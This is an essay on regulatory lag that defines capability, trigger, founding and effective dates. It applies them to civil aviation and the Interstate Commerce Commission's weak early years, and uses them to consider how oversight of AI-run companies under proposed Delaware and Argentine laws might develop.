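# How long regulators took to catch up with new corporate powers, and whether that history can forecast oversight of AI-run organizations

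## How companies are overseen, and what an AI-run organization is

Regulatory lag is the time between when companies start using a new capability and when public oversight of it begins. Some lag is normal, since a company can test a product on the market within months, while legislatures mostly act after complaints accumulate. American railroads had been running for more than half a century when Congress created a national body to oversee them in 1887. During the lag, people outside the company (customers, competitors, bystanders, sometimes taxpayers) bear any harm the new capability causes, and a private lawsuit is often their only remedy.

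In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted laws for companies in which AI systems would make the business decisions. Earlier changes in corporate practice can be dated by when the practice began, when a law addressed it, and when firms started to obey that law. Comparing those dates requires some understanding of what oversight consists of and why it is slow.

### From statute to sanction

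Oversight of companies in the United States runs through six links: a statute, an agency, rules, inspection, sanctions and court review.

A statute forbids or requires something, usually in general terms. In the United States, passing one takes majorities in two chambers and, normally, the president's signature. The bill competes with every other bill for time, and the industry it targets lobbies against it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a legal history of American agencies and the technologies they faced, traces the railroad law of 1887 to decades of organizing by farmers and to earlier state laws. A disaster that pushes a bill to the top of the agenda, which political scientists call a focusing event, can speed its passage. In the European Union, legislation also takes time because the Commission, the Parliament and the national ministers must reconcile three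 versions of a text.

Congress then has to give the job of carrying out the statute to an existing agency or to a new one, which needs leaders, staff and money. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), created in 1887 to regulate railroads, was the first federal agency of the modern kind, and Congress abolished it in 1995. Kara Stein, a board member of the US audit overseer, recounts the ICC's history in The Regulatory Review's *Shifting the Regulatory Paradigm* (2023). She recalls that in the 1950s the political scientist Marver Bernstein compared regulation to a human life, with gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In Bernstein's terms, regulatory lag covers gestation and any part of its youth that an agency spends without usable powers.

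Rulemaking is the process by which an agency turns a statute into detailed binding rules. The 1887 law required "just and reasonable" railroad rates, but somebody still had to decide what that meant for a particular line. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (updated July 2026) describes the default procedure. The agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It reads the comments, revises the text if it sees reason to, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and replies to the comments. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, with some exceptions. If the rule is significant, a White House office also reviews it and collects other agencies' views, once before the proposal and again before the final version. This is why *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* (Dudley,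 2021) lists interagency review twice among the stages.

The two 30-day periods add up to about two months, but real rules take much longer. In 2009 the GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress) reviewed 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Caputo gives the recent example of the Environmental Protection Agency's revised limit for fine soot in the air. Changing that one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo blames procedure that has built up since 1887 and agencies that write with a future lawsuit in mind. Those are probably part of the reason, but people would fight over a limit that affects both public health and the costs of many industries under any procedure.

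Agencies may skip the proposal and the comment period when these would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." They can then issue an interim final rule, which is open to comment only after it is issued. The GAO reported in 2026 that agencies still asked for comments on 99 percent of the interim final rules it reviewed.

Inspection means finding out what firms do. The ICC compelled testimony, examined company books and imposed uniform reports. Inspection can be slower than writing rules, as it was after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and computerized high-frequency trading came under suspicion. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from June 2013 on how fast legislators and regulators respond to inventions, collects press and law-review accounts of the episode. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which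 already had authority over exchanges, published new rules on 10 June, about five weeks after the crash. The rules halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five. But the SEC could not follow orders through the market from origin to execution. In 2012, according to press reports, a full audit trail was still several years away, and the stopgap system left out the third of trading that took place off the exchanges.

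An agency that finds a violation can fine the firm, order it to stop or, in some industries, take away its license. For example, the SEC fined the operator of the New York Stock Exchange $5 million for allegedly giving some customers trading information early. An agency has to prove its case, and the firm can contest it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, certain penalty cases that agencies used to decide in-house must go before a jury in federal court, which has likely slowed sanctions.

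Firms can also challenge the rule itself. A court may throw out a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or was adopted without a required procedure. It may also order an agency to act if the agency has delayed unreasonably, so review sometimes shortens a lag. But it can lengthen one by sending the matter back to Congress. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never clearly given the ICC power to set rates, and the commission had to wait until 1906 for a new statute.

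Two further rulings have recently changed these links. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which makes it riskier for an agency to stretch an old law to cover a new technology. *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The effect of that second ruling on the speed of oversight is hard to guess, because a president can now push a reluctant commission to act or stop a willing one.

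### What counts as a new corporate capability

A new corporate capability is something firms can now do to outsiders that the drafters of existing law did not foresee. It counts as one only once firms use it commercially, on a scale that can hurt people who had no say in it.

Some existing law usually applies to companies even before regulators catch up with them. On 26 August 1871, a speeding locomotive hit a standing passenger train at Revere, near Boston, killing 29 passengers. The railroad was liable for negligence under ordinary law, so victims could claim compensation, but nobody had told it beforehand how to run its trains. Although Massachusetts had set up a railroad commission two years earlier, an investigation found, as Caputo recounts, that "the corporation had broken no existing law."

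Nine capabilities have histories that fit the definition:

- Railroads could charge a farmer with only one line to market whatever they liked, and favor the large shipper over the small one.
- The trusts of the 1880s put competing firms under a single board of trustees, who could then fix prices for an industry.
- In the 1920s companies and banks sold securities to the general public with no federal duty to disclose what stood behind them.
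- Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a loan default. Banks built up so many that one firm's failure could bring down others.
- Radio stations could drown out each other's signals by broadcasting on the same frequency.
- Carmakers sold millions of vehicles whose design helped decide who survived a crash.
- Internet platforms spread what their users write, libels included, to a mass audience without an editor reading it first.
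- Crypto exchanges hold customers' digital money and trade it, often outside the rules for banks and brokers.
- Generative AI companies sell systems that produce text, images and computer code on request, for honest users and for fraudsters.

### Lag and delay

*Regulatory lags for New Technology* distinguishes regulatory delay from regulatory lag. Regulatory delay is the time between a technology becoming feasible and a public body permitting it. The usual example is a new medicine, which a company can't sell until it has satisfied the regulator. Regulatory lag is the time between firms starting to use a technology and the law catching up. The wait harms the company and its would-be customers during a delay, and outsiders during a lag.

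Much of the economic research is about delay, or something close to it, rather than lag. The notes cite a 1979 study of car insurance by Ippolito, in which price changes took 11 months in American states that left prices alone and 21 months in states that regulated them. For lag, the notes give only their own rough estimates: more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars, and about 30 for computer hacking. The trading and car figures are minimums because the wait was still going on in 2013. The hacking figure depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Hobbyists learned to trick the telephone network in the mid-1960s, Congress passed a computer fraud act in the mid-1980s, and serious law enforcement is usually dated to a Secret Service operation in 1990. Counting from the mid-1960s, the lag was roughly 20 years to the statute and 25 to its forceful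 use.

The assumption in the notes was that software, including AI, would face lag but hardly any delay. AI-run companies could face both. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a bill not yet introduced in November, would create a permission scheme. An applicant would need approval from a state committee, which would have 30 days to decide, with some room for extension. An approved applicant would have 24 months to complete its test. The Secretary of State could demand its records, suspend it immediately and order the company's dissolution. The committee's rules and decisions would be exempt from the state's ordinary rulemaking procedure and from judicial review under it. These exemptions would remove two of the steps that slow federal agencies the most.

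However, permission schemes cause delay only if firms need the permission. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat Nay's 2023 argument that in several states no law clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company. Both have an interest in the bill, Nay as head of an AI company and Patibanda-Sanchez as Delaware's Secretary of State. The argument is also limited by Delaware's corporation statute, which requires human directors. But a limited liability company needs no board, so the law does seem to leave room for an AI agent to run one.

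### What an AI-run organization is

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating and managerial decisions, with humans setting goals or intervening rarely. Operating decisions include prices, stock and replies to customers. Managerial decisions include whom to hire and how to spend the budget. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna makes both kinds of decisions. An AI agent is software that takes actions towards a goal by itself, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. Luna has human employees, and even a firm with thousands of workers would count as AI-run if AI systems decided what the workers did.

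Most companies that use AI fall outside the definition. Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, call them AI-augmented. Uber's software matches drivers with passengers and sets fares, but managers choose the policy behind it and step in when something unusual happens. In an autonomous business model, as they define it, AI handles the day-to-day running while owners and leaders set goals and constraints, much as the passenger in a self-driving car picks the destination and can take over in an emergency. They describe a continuum between the two, and some firms are hard to place on it. Swan AI, an Israeli start-up, aimed for $30 million in yearly revenue with its three founders, more than twenty AI agents and no other employees. The agents do most of the work there, but it is less clear whether they also make most of the managerial decisions, because the founders still choose the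 strategy.

A company that sells AI differs from an AI-run organization, though it could become one someday. OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI models, but human executives and directors run both firms. An AI-run organization might be a shop or a freight broker that rents its model from one of them. A law about what AI developers may release would affect such a business only indirectly.

Lawyers have started to draft legal forms for such organizations. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "A-corp," a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and no act would legally bind the company without it. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AIs. In the Delaware bill, the "manager" is an AI agent that the company's sole owner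 has chosen to conduct the business. The agent is presumed to have intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, which matters because much of the law depends on intent. Argentina's bill makes human shareholders optional, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, points out that even its most autonomous format needs a human representative and a human founder with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

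The drafters keep a human within reach of the law because sanctions require one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI has legal personhood, or a body or feelings through which punishment could work, so the law traces every act back to a person. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. An AI manager makes countless decisions that no human reviews, and penalizing an owner who could not have prevented a harm does little to deter it. They want the law to threaten the A-corp's own assets, reasoning that AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals and so will try not to lose them. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, hold that the key question is still how to divide rights and duties among human beings. The disagreement is over whether AI managers would respond to liability as a well-run firm does, and there is little experience so far to settle it.

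Reference-class forecasting could be used to estimate how long oversight of AI-run organizations will take. The method predicts a new case from the spread of outcomes in similar past cases, then adjusts for the new case's own details. It requires consistent measurements of past regulatory lags and a reason to think that AI-run organizations belong with the earlier cases.

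## Four dates that define a regulatory lag

The length of a regulatory lag depends on which start and end dates are chosen, and in civil aviation the choice is open to dispute. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903 and the United States first regulated civil flying nationally in 1926, so one answer is 23 years. But the count could start later, since there were no airlines in 1903, or end earlier, since Britain had a law on aircraft by 1911.

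### The dates and the intervals

Each case needs four dates:

- The capability date is the year the new capability was in commercial use on a scale that could harm outsiders. An invention or a demonstration is too early.
- The trigger date is the date of the crash, scandal, court ruling or other event that put a law on the agenda. Some laws have no trigger.
- The founding date is the date a national statute or agency aimed at the capability came into being. The statute has to put the capability under oversight, so a subsidy doesn't count.
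- The effective date is the date the overseer first used a binding power that survived challenge in court, or that firms obeyed.

The four dates are capability (C), trigger (T), founding (F) and effective power (E). F − C is the time outsiders spent without a national overseer. F − T is the time the legislature took once an event had forced the issue. E − F is the time the overseer existed without a working power. Adding F − C and E − F gives E − C, the whole wait for working oversight. F − T usually falls inside F − C, so adding it would count the same years twice.

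A legislature can look fast or slow depending on which interval is measured. If a disaster (T) comes 20 years after the capability (C), and a law (F) follows a year later, F − T is one year but F − C is 21.

### Civil aviation, measured several ways

Commercial flying over people began around 1910. *Airborne Pioneers*, DeLuca's short history of flying in Connecticut, describes Charles Hamilton of the Curtiss exhibition team flying over New Britain in July 1910. In September, another pilot flew a Wright company aircraft at the state fair. Unlike the crowds who came to watch, people living nearby had not agreed to the flights.

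Airlines are harder to date. A German company began scheduled airship flights in 1910 and carried more than 17,000 passengers over the next four years, according to Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt's *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*. The first scheduled airline to use aeroplanes opened on 1 January 1914, between St. Petersburg and Tampa in Florida, and its first flight carried one passenger, according to the University of South Florida's *Tony Jannus and the Benoist XIV*. The service was brief, as Estes notes in *Today in Aviation History*, so 1914 is weak evidence of use on a harmful scale. The government itself flew the mail when the Post Office started regular air mail in May 1918. Congress let private airlines carry mail under contract only in 1925, according to *The Foundation*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration, today's US aviation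 regulator.

The American trigger came in September 1925, when the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm. A Navy seaplane had also gone missing on a flight to Hawaii. General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect, and President Coolidge had him court-martialed. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* recounts that Coolidge feared Congress would take the issue out of his hands, so he appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which first met on 27 September. Its report led to the Air Commerce Act, which Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926.

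Both losses were military, so neither was an example of the harm airlines could do. Downs also thinks the 1925 mail law had already made some federal regulation inevitable. But several earlier bills had failed, and the *Shenandoah* affair probably brought regulation forward.

The Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots and certify aircraft. The department's Aeronautics Branch issued its first rules on 31 December 1926, with a $500 fine for failing to apply, as the FAA recounts. It issued its first certificate for an aircraft design, the Buhl Airster, on 29 March 1927, and its first pilot's license on 6 April. 29 March is a reasonable effective date because a manufacturer was by then submitting to the new rules.

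If we take exhibition flying as the capability, the American intervals are 16 years from capability to founding, about eight months from trigger to founding, and about ten months from founding to the effective date.

Britain acted sooner, but with a much weaker law. In May 1911 an aeroplane near Paris killed the French minister of war, and within two weeks Parliament had passed the Aerial Navigation Act. Winston Churchill, then Home Secretary, wanted it in force before crowds gathered for the coronation. He told Parliament it was an interim measure, to "be followed within the next two Sessions" by a fuller one (Hansard, 1911). The permanent law came in December 1920.

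Before the war, the British government could do little to regulate flying except close areas to aircraft. Pilots needed no license, as one member recalled in Hansard (1919). In July 1913 the Home Secretary said that the closed areas covered only a very small part of the country (Hansard, 1913). An order of 2 August 1914 banned all flying over the United Kingdom (The Gazette, 1914). In February 1919 the air minister told Parliament that he could not let civilians fly again without a new act. British companies were by then waiting for permission, so this was regulatory delay rather than lag.

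The new rules came out on 30 April 1919. The first daily London–Paris airline service began on 25 August, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919*. Measured from that date, the lag is negative, since the rules came nearly four months earlier. But the same company had been flying parcels from Folkestone to Ghent since February. Measured from those flights, the lag is positive, at two or three months.

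| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | British Aerial Navigation Act, 1911 | 8 years |
| First powered flight, 1903 | British Air Navigation Act, 1920 | 17 years |
| First powered flight, 1903 | US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 23 years |
| First powered flight, 1903 | US Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | 55 years |
| US exhibition flying, 1910 | US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 16 years |
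| First scheduled aeroplane service, 1914 | US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 12 years |
| First scheduled aeroplane service, 1914 | US control of fares and routes, 1938 | 24 years |
| US private mail contracts, 1925 | US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | about 1 year |
| Daily London–Paris service, August 1919 | British flying rules, April 1919 | minus 4 months |

The 55-year figure is the easiest to dismiss, because it runs to the founding of the FAA, which took over work that federal officials had done since 1926. The FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* traces that work through a renamed bureau in 1934, an independent authority in 1938 and a split into two bodies in 1940. Of the other figures, an economist studying airlines could defend 12 years or one year, and someone worried about aircraft falling on bystanders could defend 16.

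### Hard cases

Many capabilities grow gradually, as flying did, so no single starting year is correct. The best available rule is to start from the first year of repeated commercial use that exposed outsiders to harm. Where the evidence also supports a later year, the lag becomes a range. For American aviation the range is one to 16 years, which is uncomfortably wide, but a single figure would hide the uncertainty about the starting year.

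Local laws often come first. Kissimmee, a Florida town of 2,000 people, regulated its airspace in 1908, when it had no aircraft or pilots. Some residents took the ordinance for a joke, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First U.S. Air Law Was In a Town Without Airplanes*. The town's first flying machine arrived in 1911. Connecticut began registering aircraft and licensing pilots in June of that year, 15 years before the federal government did. The British Act was six days older than Connecticut's statute, and the Paris police had required permits for balloon flights in 1784, although DeLuca calls the Connecticut statute the world's first aviation law.

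Only a national law counts for the founding date here, because a company operating nationwide can escape a local law by moving. This rule overstates how long people in places like Connecticut went unprotected.

Older law may also partly cover the new conduct. In 1822 a New York court held a balloonist liable for damage done by the crowd his landing attracted, as Sand and colleagues recount. Churchill dropped a clause from his 1911 bill and said he would rely on the common law. That law left a large gap, because if two aeroplanes collided and both pilots died, a person hurt by the wreckage could not show whose negligence had caused it, as a member pointed out in the 1919 debate. An 1875 customs statute gave British officials powers over ships, but aircraft were not legally ships, so the government asked for a new act, as the war minister explained in Hansard (1913). The account of a case should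 include such partial cover, but partial cover does not change the founding date.

Finally, an agency can lose its powers. Federal regulators controlled American airline fares and routes from 1938, and the Civil Aeronautics Board took over that job in 1940. A 1978 law phased out the control, and the Board closed at the end of 1984, while the FAA continued to regulate safety. The removal doesn't change the lag before 1938, but it needs its own date. If the legislature later restores the power, a second lag runs from the removal to the restoration. Some agencies, such as the railroad commission of 1887, start out weak, and this appears as a long interval between the date the agency was founded and the date it became effective.

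### Four problems that people call "lagging"

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that "lag" is a useful word at all. People claim that law fails to keep up with technology without defining what keeping up would mean, Bennett Moses wrote in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003). All conduct is already subject to law, she pointed out, and killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder. Later, Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, separated four problems that the complaint runs together:

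- New conduct may need a special law. Railroads endangered workers and neighbors and concentrated economic power.
- It may be unclear how existing law applies. Illinois judges had to decide whether a rail line was a public road or private property, which affected who paid for injured animals. They decided it one way and then the other, and the railroad won both times.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little. An 1842 ruling treated railroad workers as having accepted the dangers of the job, partly because they seemed best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers later put the companies in a better position to do so, but only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars of 1890 had train brakes. Congress required safety equipment in 1893.
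- A rule may be obsolete. Some states let farmers claim for damage by cattle only if they had put up a proper fence, in order to keep the range open. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, and the rule no longer had that effect.

The four dates are a good measure of the first problem, the need for special laws, but a poor measure of the others. A court can end uncertainty with one judgment, which leaves no founding date to record. An obsolete rule is a law that stayed in force too long, which the interval between a new capability and a new statute doesn't show. A lag figure therefore measures only the delay in making special laws, not whether the rest of the law was adequate.

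A long lag may also reflect a correct judgment that no special law was needed. In the 1919 debate, Oswald Mosley argued that heavy penalties for negligence would protect the public better than inspectors would. Another member, who had manufactured aeroplanes during the war, replied that buses, ships and trains already ran under government inspection and that flying was more dangerous. Parliament chose inspection. If it had agreed with Mosley, Britain's measured lag would be longer, but the public would not necessarily have been worse protected.

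Bennett Moses also excludes inventions made by lawyers, such as tax loopholes, because their designers usually mean to get around a rule. Nobody built railroads to evade the law, but the trusts of the 1880s were a legal device, like tax loopholes, so their designers may have intended part of the lag in regulating them.

### Cases that are still running

A case is censored if its lag has not ended when someone measures it, so only a minimum is known. At the end of 1925, for example, American exhibition flying had gone 15 years without a federal law, so the correct entry then was "at least 15 years."

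Censored cases, where no law has passed yet, are easy to mishandle. Suppose two countries regulated a capability after four and six years, and a third has gone ten years without a law. Leaving out the third country gives an average of five years, which is too low because it drops the slowest case. Counting the third country's lag as ten years gives an average of 6.7, which is still too low because that country still has no law. The median is safer because it stays at six years however long the third country takes.

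The intervals can be censored separately. If a new agency has not yet used a binding power, the interval from capability to founding is complete, but the interval from founding to effective oversight is censored. While a case is ongoing, we also can't tell whether the law is late or will never come.

### The protocol

The same steps apply to every case from the railroads to generative AI:

1. Say what firms can newly do to outsiders before looking up any dates. "Aviation" is too vague, while "flying for money over people who have not agreed to it" will do.
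2. Set the capability date at the first year of repeated commercial use that exposed outsiders to harm. Give a range if the evidence supports more than one year.
3. Set the trigger date only if there is evidence connecting the event to the law. Otherwise leave it blank.
4. Set the founding date at the first national statute or agency that put the capability under oversight. Note local laws, subsidies and older statutes separately.
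5. Set the effective date at the first binding act that survived in court or that firms obeyed. Publishing a rule is not enough.
6. Subtract calendar years, or use months where the gap is under two years. Keep negative lags.
7. If the overseer later loses the power, record when, and start a second lag from that date.
8. Mark any interval still open in December 2026 as "at least" its present length.

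## Founding a regulator and giving it power: the railroads

For about two decades after its founding in February 1887, the Interstate Commerce Commission held hearings and issued orders but could not make a railroad obey them. Historians still disagree about whether anyone intended it to lack that power for so long.

### What railroads could do to shippers

A railroad spends about the same on track, bridges and interest whether or not it carries one more carload. It gains from any shipment that brings in more than the small extra cost of hauling it, so it will cut its price steeply to win freight from a competitor. Where it has no competitor, it can charge far more.

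Suppose a railroad runs 400 miles from an inland city to a port, passing a village 250 miles from the port. Hauling an extra carload of wheat to the port costs the railroad $20 from the city and $15 from the village. A rival line also serves the city and charges $30, so the railroad charges $30 there too. No other line serves the village, and the railroad charges $45 there. The village farmer pays $15 more than the city merchant for a journey 150 miles shorter.

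Railroads had a serious defense of long-haul and short-haul discrimination, the practice of charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. Suppose a railroad carries wheat from a distant city at a lower rate than wheat from a village along the way, and the city wheat still contributes $10 a carload towards the track. If a law forced the railroad to charge both places the same, it might give up the city traffic and leave the village to pay for the whole line. This defense did not help a farmer whose neighbors farther down the line could ship for less and undersell him.

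A rebate was a refund, usually secret, to a favored customer. A large shipper could get back part of the published rate by threatening to move its freight to another line, while its smaller rivals paid in full. A pool was an agreement among competing railroads to divide traffic or revenue in fixed shares, so that none of them gained by cutting prices. Pools hurt shippers as a group. In the example, a pool between the two lines serving the city would let both charge more than $30.

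### From the Granger laws to the Interstate Commerce Act

Farmers turned first to their state legislatures. In the 1870s several Midwestern states passed "Granger laws," named after the Grange, a farmers' association. *With Iron Interlaced*, Strub's study of early railroad regulation, includes Iowa's 1874 law among them. Some of these laws fixed maximum rates, and others let a state commission set them. Massachusetts and New York chose commissions that could only investigate and advise. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, argues that the difference mattered little in practice, and cites a Senate committee's finding that Massachusetts railroads obeyed their commission out of self-interest.

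In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court held that a state could limit the prices of a business in which the public had an interest. It applied the same principle to railroads in companion cases. The railroads had argued that only Congress could regulate interstate commerce. The University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws* recounts that the Court answered that states could act on matters of domestic concern while there was no federal law.

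The Court changed its mind in the *Wabash* case of October 1886. The Wabash railroad had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer. Illinois law forbade charging more for the shorter trip. The Court ruled that a state could not regulate a shipment that crossed its border, even for the part inside the state. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so nobody could now regulate the rates on such shipments.

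Congress had been debating the problem for nearly twenty years, and vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* counts more than 150 bills in that time. The *Wabash* ruling meant that Congress could no longer leave the matter to the states. A little over three months later, on 4 February 1887, the Interstate Commerce Act became law.

In *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, a 2012 symposium by Kearney, Speta and colleagues, the legal historian James Ely calls the Act an untidy compromise between very different House and Senate bills. The Act required reasonable rates and banned rebates and pools. It also forbade charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one on the same line, but only under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions." Five commissioners could hold hearings and order a railroad to stop breaking the law. They could not set a rate, or suspend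 a new one while they investigated it, as a Cato Institute article (2015) points out.

### How the commission lost in court

A shipper who thought a rate unfair had to complain to the commission first. If the commission agreed, it issued an order, which the railroad could ignore. The commission then had to ask a federal court to enforce the order, while the railroad kept charging the old rate. In court the railroad could bring evidence it had not shown the commission, and the judge decided the whole case from scratch. Appeals could follow, and the average case took four years to reach a final judgment (Merrill, 2011, *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model*).

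The commission was cautious at first and granted many exemptions from the long-haul and short-haul rule. In the 1890s it began to challenge rates more often. It reasoned that its power to condemn an unreasonable rate must include the power to set a reasonable one. The Supreme Court rejected this on 24 May 1897 in the Maximum Freight Rate case, *ICC v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway*. The Court observed that several state laws had explicitly given their commissions the power to set rates, and that Congress had used no such language. The commission could still find that a past rate had been too high. But if it condemned a rate of 50 cents, the railroad could switch to 49 cents, and the shipper would have to start again.

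Later that year the *Alabama Midland* case took away much of the commission's remaining power. Freight cost more to Troy, Alabama, than to Montgomery, which lay farther along the same route. The Court held that competition at Montgomery could make the circumstances there dissimilar, so the higher charge to Troy could be lawful. Competition at the farther point was the usual reason for this kind of pricing, so the exception covered most of the cases the rule was meant to stop. The Court also confirmed that judges could take new evidence and need not accept the commission's findings of fact. Justice Harlan, dissenting, wrote that the ruling "goes far to make that commission a useless body for all practical purposes."

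The usual figure for the commission's record in the Supreme Court is 15 losses in 16 rate cases, as given in the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*, but other accounts count differently. The encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway* credits the commission with one successful appeal between 1897 and 1906. Landry and Stone's *The Trans-Missouri Case* counts one success in the decade after 1887, the *Trans-Missouri* ruling against a rate-fixing association. That ruling is an odd one to count as a success for the commission, because the case arose under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890. The economist John Kay also describes the commission as crestfallen at the result, because it thought railroads should be free to confer on rates. The exact record is therefore uncertain, but in all three accounts the commission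 lost almost every time.

By 1903 the commission was telling Congress that it could "investigate and report," and that its orders had "no binding effect."

### How the commission got its power

The Elkins Act of 1903 required railroads to keep to their published rates and made both the railroad and the shipper liable for rebates. Constitutional Law Reporter's *Railroad Regulation Under the Elkins and Hepburn Acts* (2016) presents the law as part of President Theodore Roosevelt's effort to strengthen oversight. The law also suited the railroads, which lost revenue whenever a large shipper pressured them into a rebate. It did nothing about published rates that were too high.

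Roosevelt had campaigned on regulatory reform in 1904. The House passed a bill soon afterwards, but it stalled in the Senate. In 1906 Congressman William Hepburn introduced another, which the commission had drafted. The Hepburn Act became law on 29 June 1906 and allowed the commission to set a maximum rate after condemning the existing one at a hearing, as Gordon recounts in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*.

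Merrill thinks another provision mattered at least as much. The commission's orders would now take effect automatically, after at least 30 days, unless a court suspended them. Each violation could cost a railroad $5,000. Under the old law the commission had to sue to enforce an order, and delay helped the railroad, but now a railroad that wanted to block an order had to sue and persuade a judge before it took effect.

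This made the judge's role the main issue in a Senate debate that lasted nearly four months. One group of senators wanted judges to ask only whether a rate was so low that it confiscated the railroad's property. The Constitution required at least that much review, because the Supreme Court had held in 1890 that a state could not make its commission's rates immune from all review. The other group wanted judges to retry the whole case, as before. Neither side got its wording adopted, and the Act left the question to the courts.

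The Supreme Court then began to defer to the commission. In 1907 it upheld a commission order against a railroad that wanted the judges to adopt rules on when a rate was reasonable. The Court replied that weighing the evidence was the commission's job. In January 1910 it said that judges could not set aside a lawful order because they thought it unwise, and in 1912 it settled on asking whether "substantial evidence" supported the commission. Merrill interprets this as a strategic retreat by judges who feared that Congress would otherwise do something more drastic. The 1907 decision supports that interpretation because the order had been made under the original Act, so the change came from the judges rather than from new statutory wording.

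The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 filled most of the remaining gaps in the commission's powers. It let the commission suspend a proposed rate increase while investigating it, and it made the railroad prove that the increase was reasonable. It also removed the phrase about similar circumstances that had caused the commission to lose *Alabama Midland*. Congress also created a Commerce Court to review the commission's orders, but abolished it three years later.

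### The four dates

The capability here is setting rates for shippers who have no alternative. American railroads carried paying passengers from 1830, but the early lines were short, and many ran beside roads and waterways that shippers could use instead. Caputo cites figures of 9,000 miles of track by 1850 and 166,000 by 1890. About 1850 is a reasonable date for the capability, and 1830 is the earliest defensible one.

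*Wabash* is the trigger, although farmers had already done most to put a law on the agenda. The effective date is harder to choose, but 1910 is a better choice than an earlier year because by then the commission had the power to set rates and the courts were letting it use that power. In *ICC v. Chicago, Burlington & Quincy R. Co* (1910), decided on 31 May, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a lower court in a dispute over orders reducing freight rates. The commission had some influence before 1906, and some railroads complied with its early orders, but compliance was optional. The order upheld in 1907 came under the old law, which gave it no force of its own.

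| Date or interval | American railroads | If another date is used |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | about 1850 | 1830, first passenger service |
| Trigger date | October 1886, *Wabash* | none |
| Founding date | February 1887 | none |
| Effective date | 1910 | 1907, first order upheld after the Hepburn Act |
| Capability to founding | 37 years | 57 years |
| Trigger to founding | about 3 months | none |
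| Founding to effective | 23 years | 20 years |
| Capability to effective | 60 years | 77 to 80 years |

Congress took three months to act after *Wabash*, and the country then waited more than twenty years for the law to work.

### Accident or design

On the traditional account, Congress meant to protect the public and hostile judges stopped it, so the gap was unintended. The Act's bans on rebates, pools and discrimination fit this account, as does some evidence from prices. Discrimination against places with a single railroad eased somewhat after 1887, even though the commission was weak.

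Ely blames Congress instead. Legislators could have copied the rate-setting language of the state laws but did not. After the 1897 rulings, they left the commission without new powers for most of a decade. Meanwhile, its existence satisfied voters who wanted the government to do something. Merrill is less critical of Congress. Many bills to strengthen the commission circulated after 1897, but shippers wanted rate cuts with little court review, while railroads wanted legal pools and a specialized court. Neither side could win, and that kind of stalemate can keep an agency weak for years without anyone planning it.

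The historian Gabriel Kolko went further in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), arguing that railroad leaders were among the main supporters of federal regulation because their private pools kept breaking down and they wanted the government to hold prices steady. If Kolko was right, a commission that could stop rebates but couldn't cut rates was close to what the industry wanted, and its lack of power to cut rates was at least partly deliberate. The best-known evidence is a letter in which Charles Francis Adams, the president of the Union Pacific railroad, told a congressman that the public should get "something having a good sound, but quite harmless" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Regulatory Capture and Judicial Incentives*, 2010).

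The letter is good evidence of what Adams wanted, but weaker evidence of why Congress voted as it did. The Act banned pools, which the railroads wanted to legalize above all. *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) argues that neither the public nor the railroads simply won. It traces the mixed result to committees and to the need for majorities in two chambers where different interests were strong.

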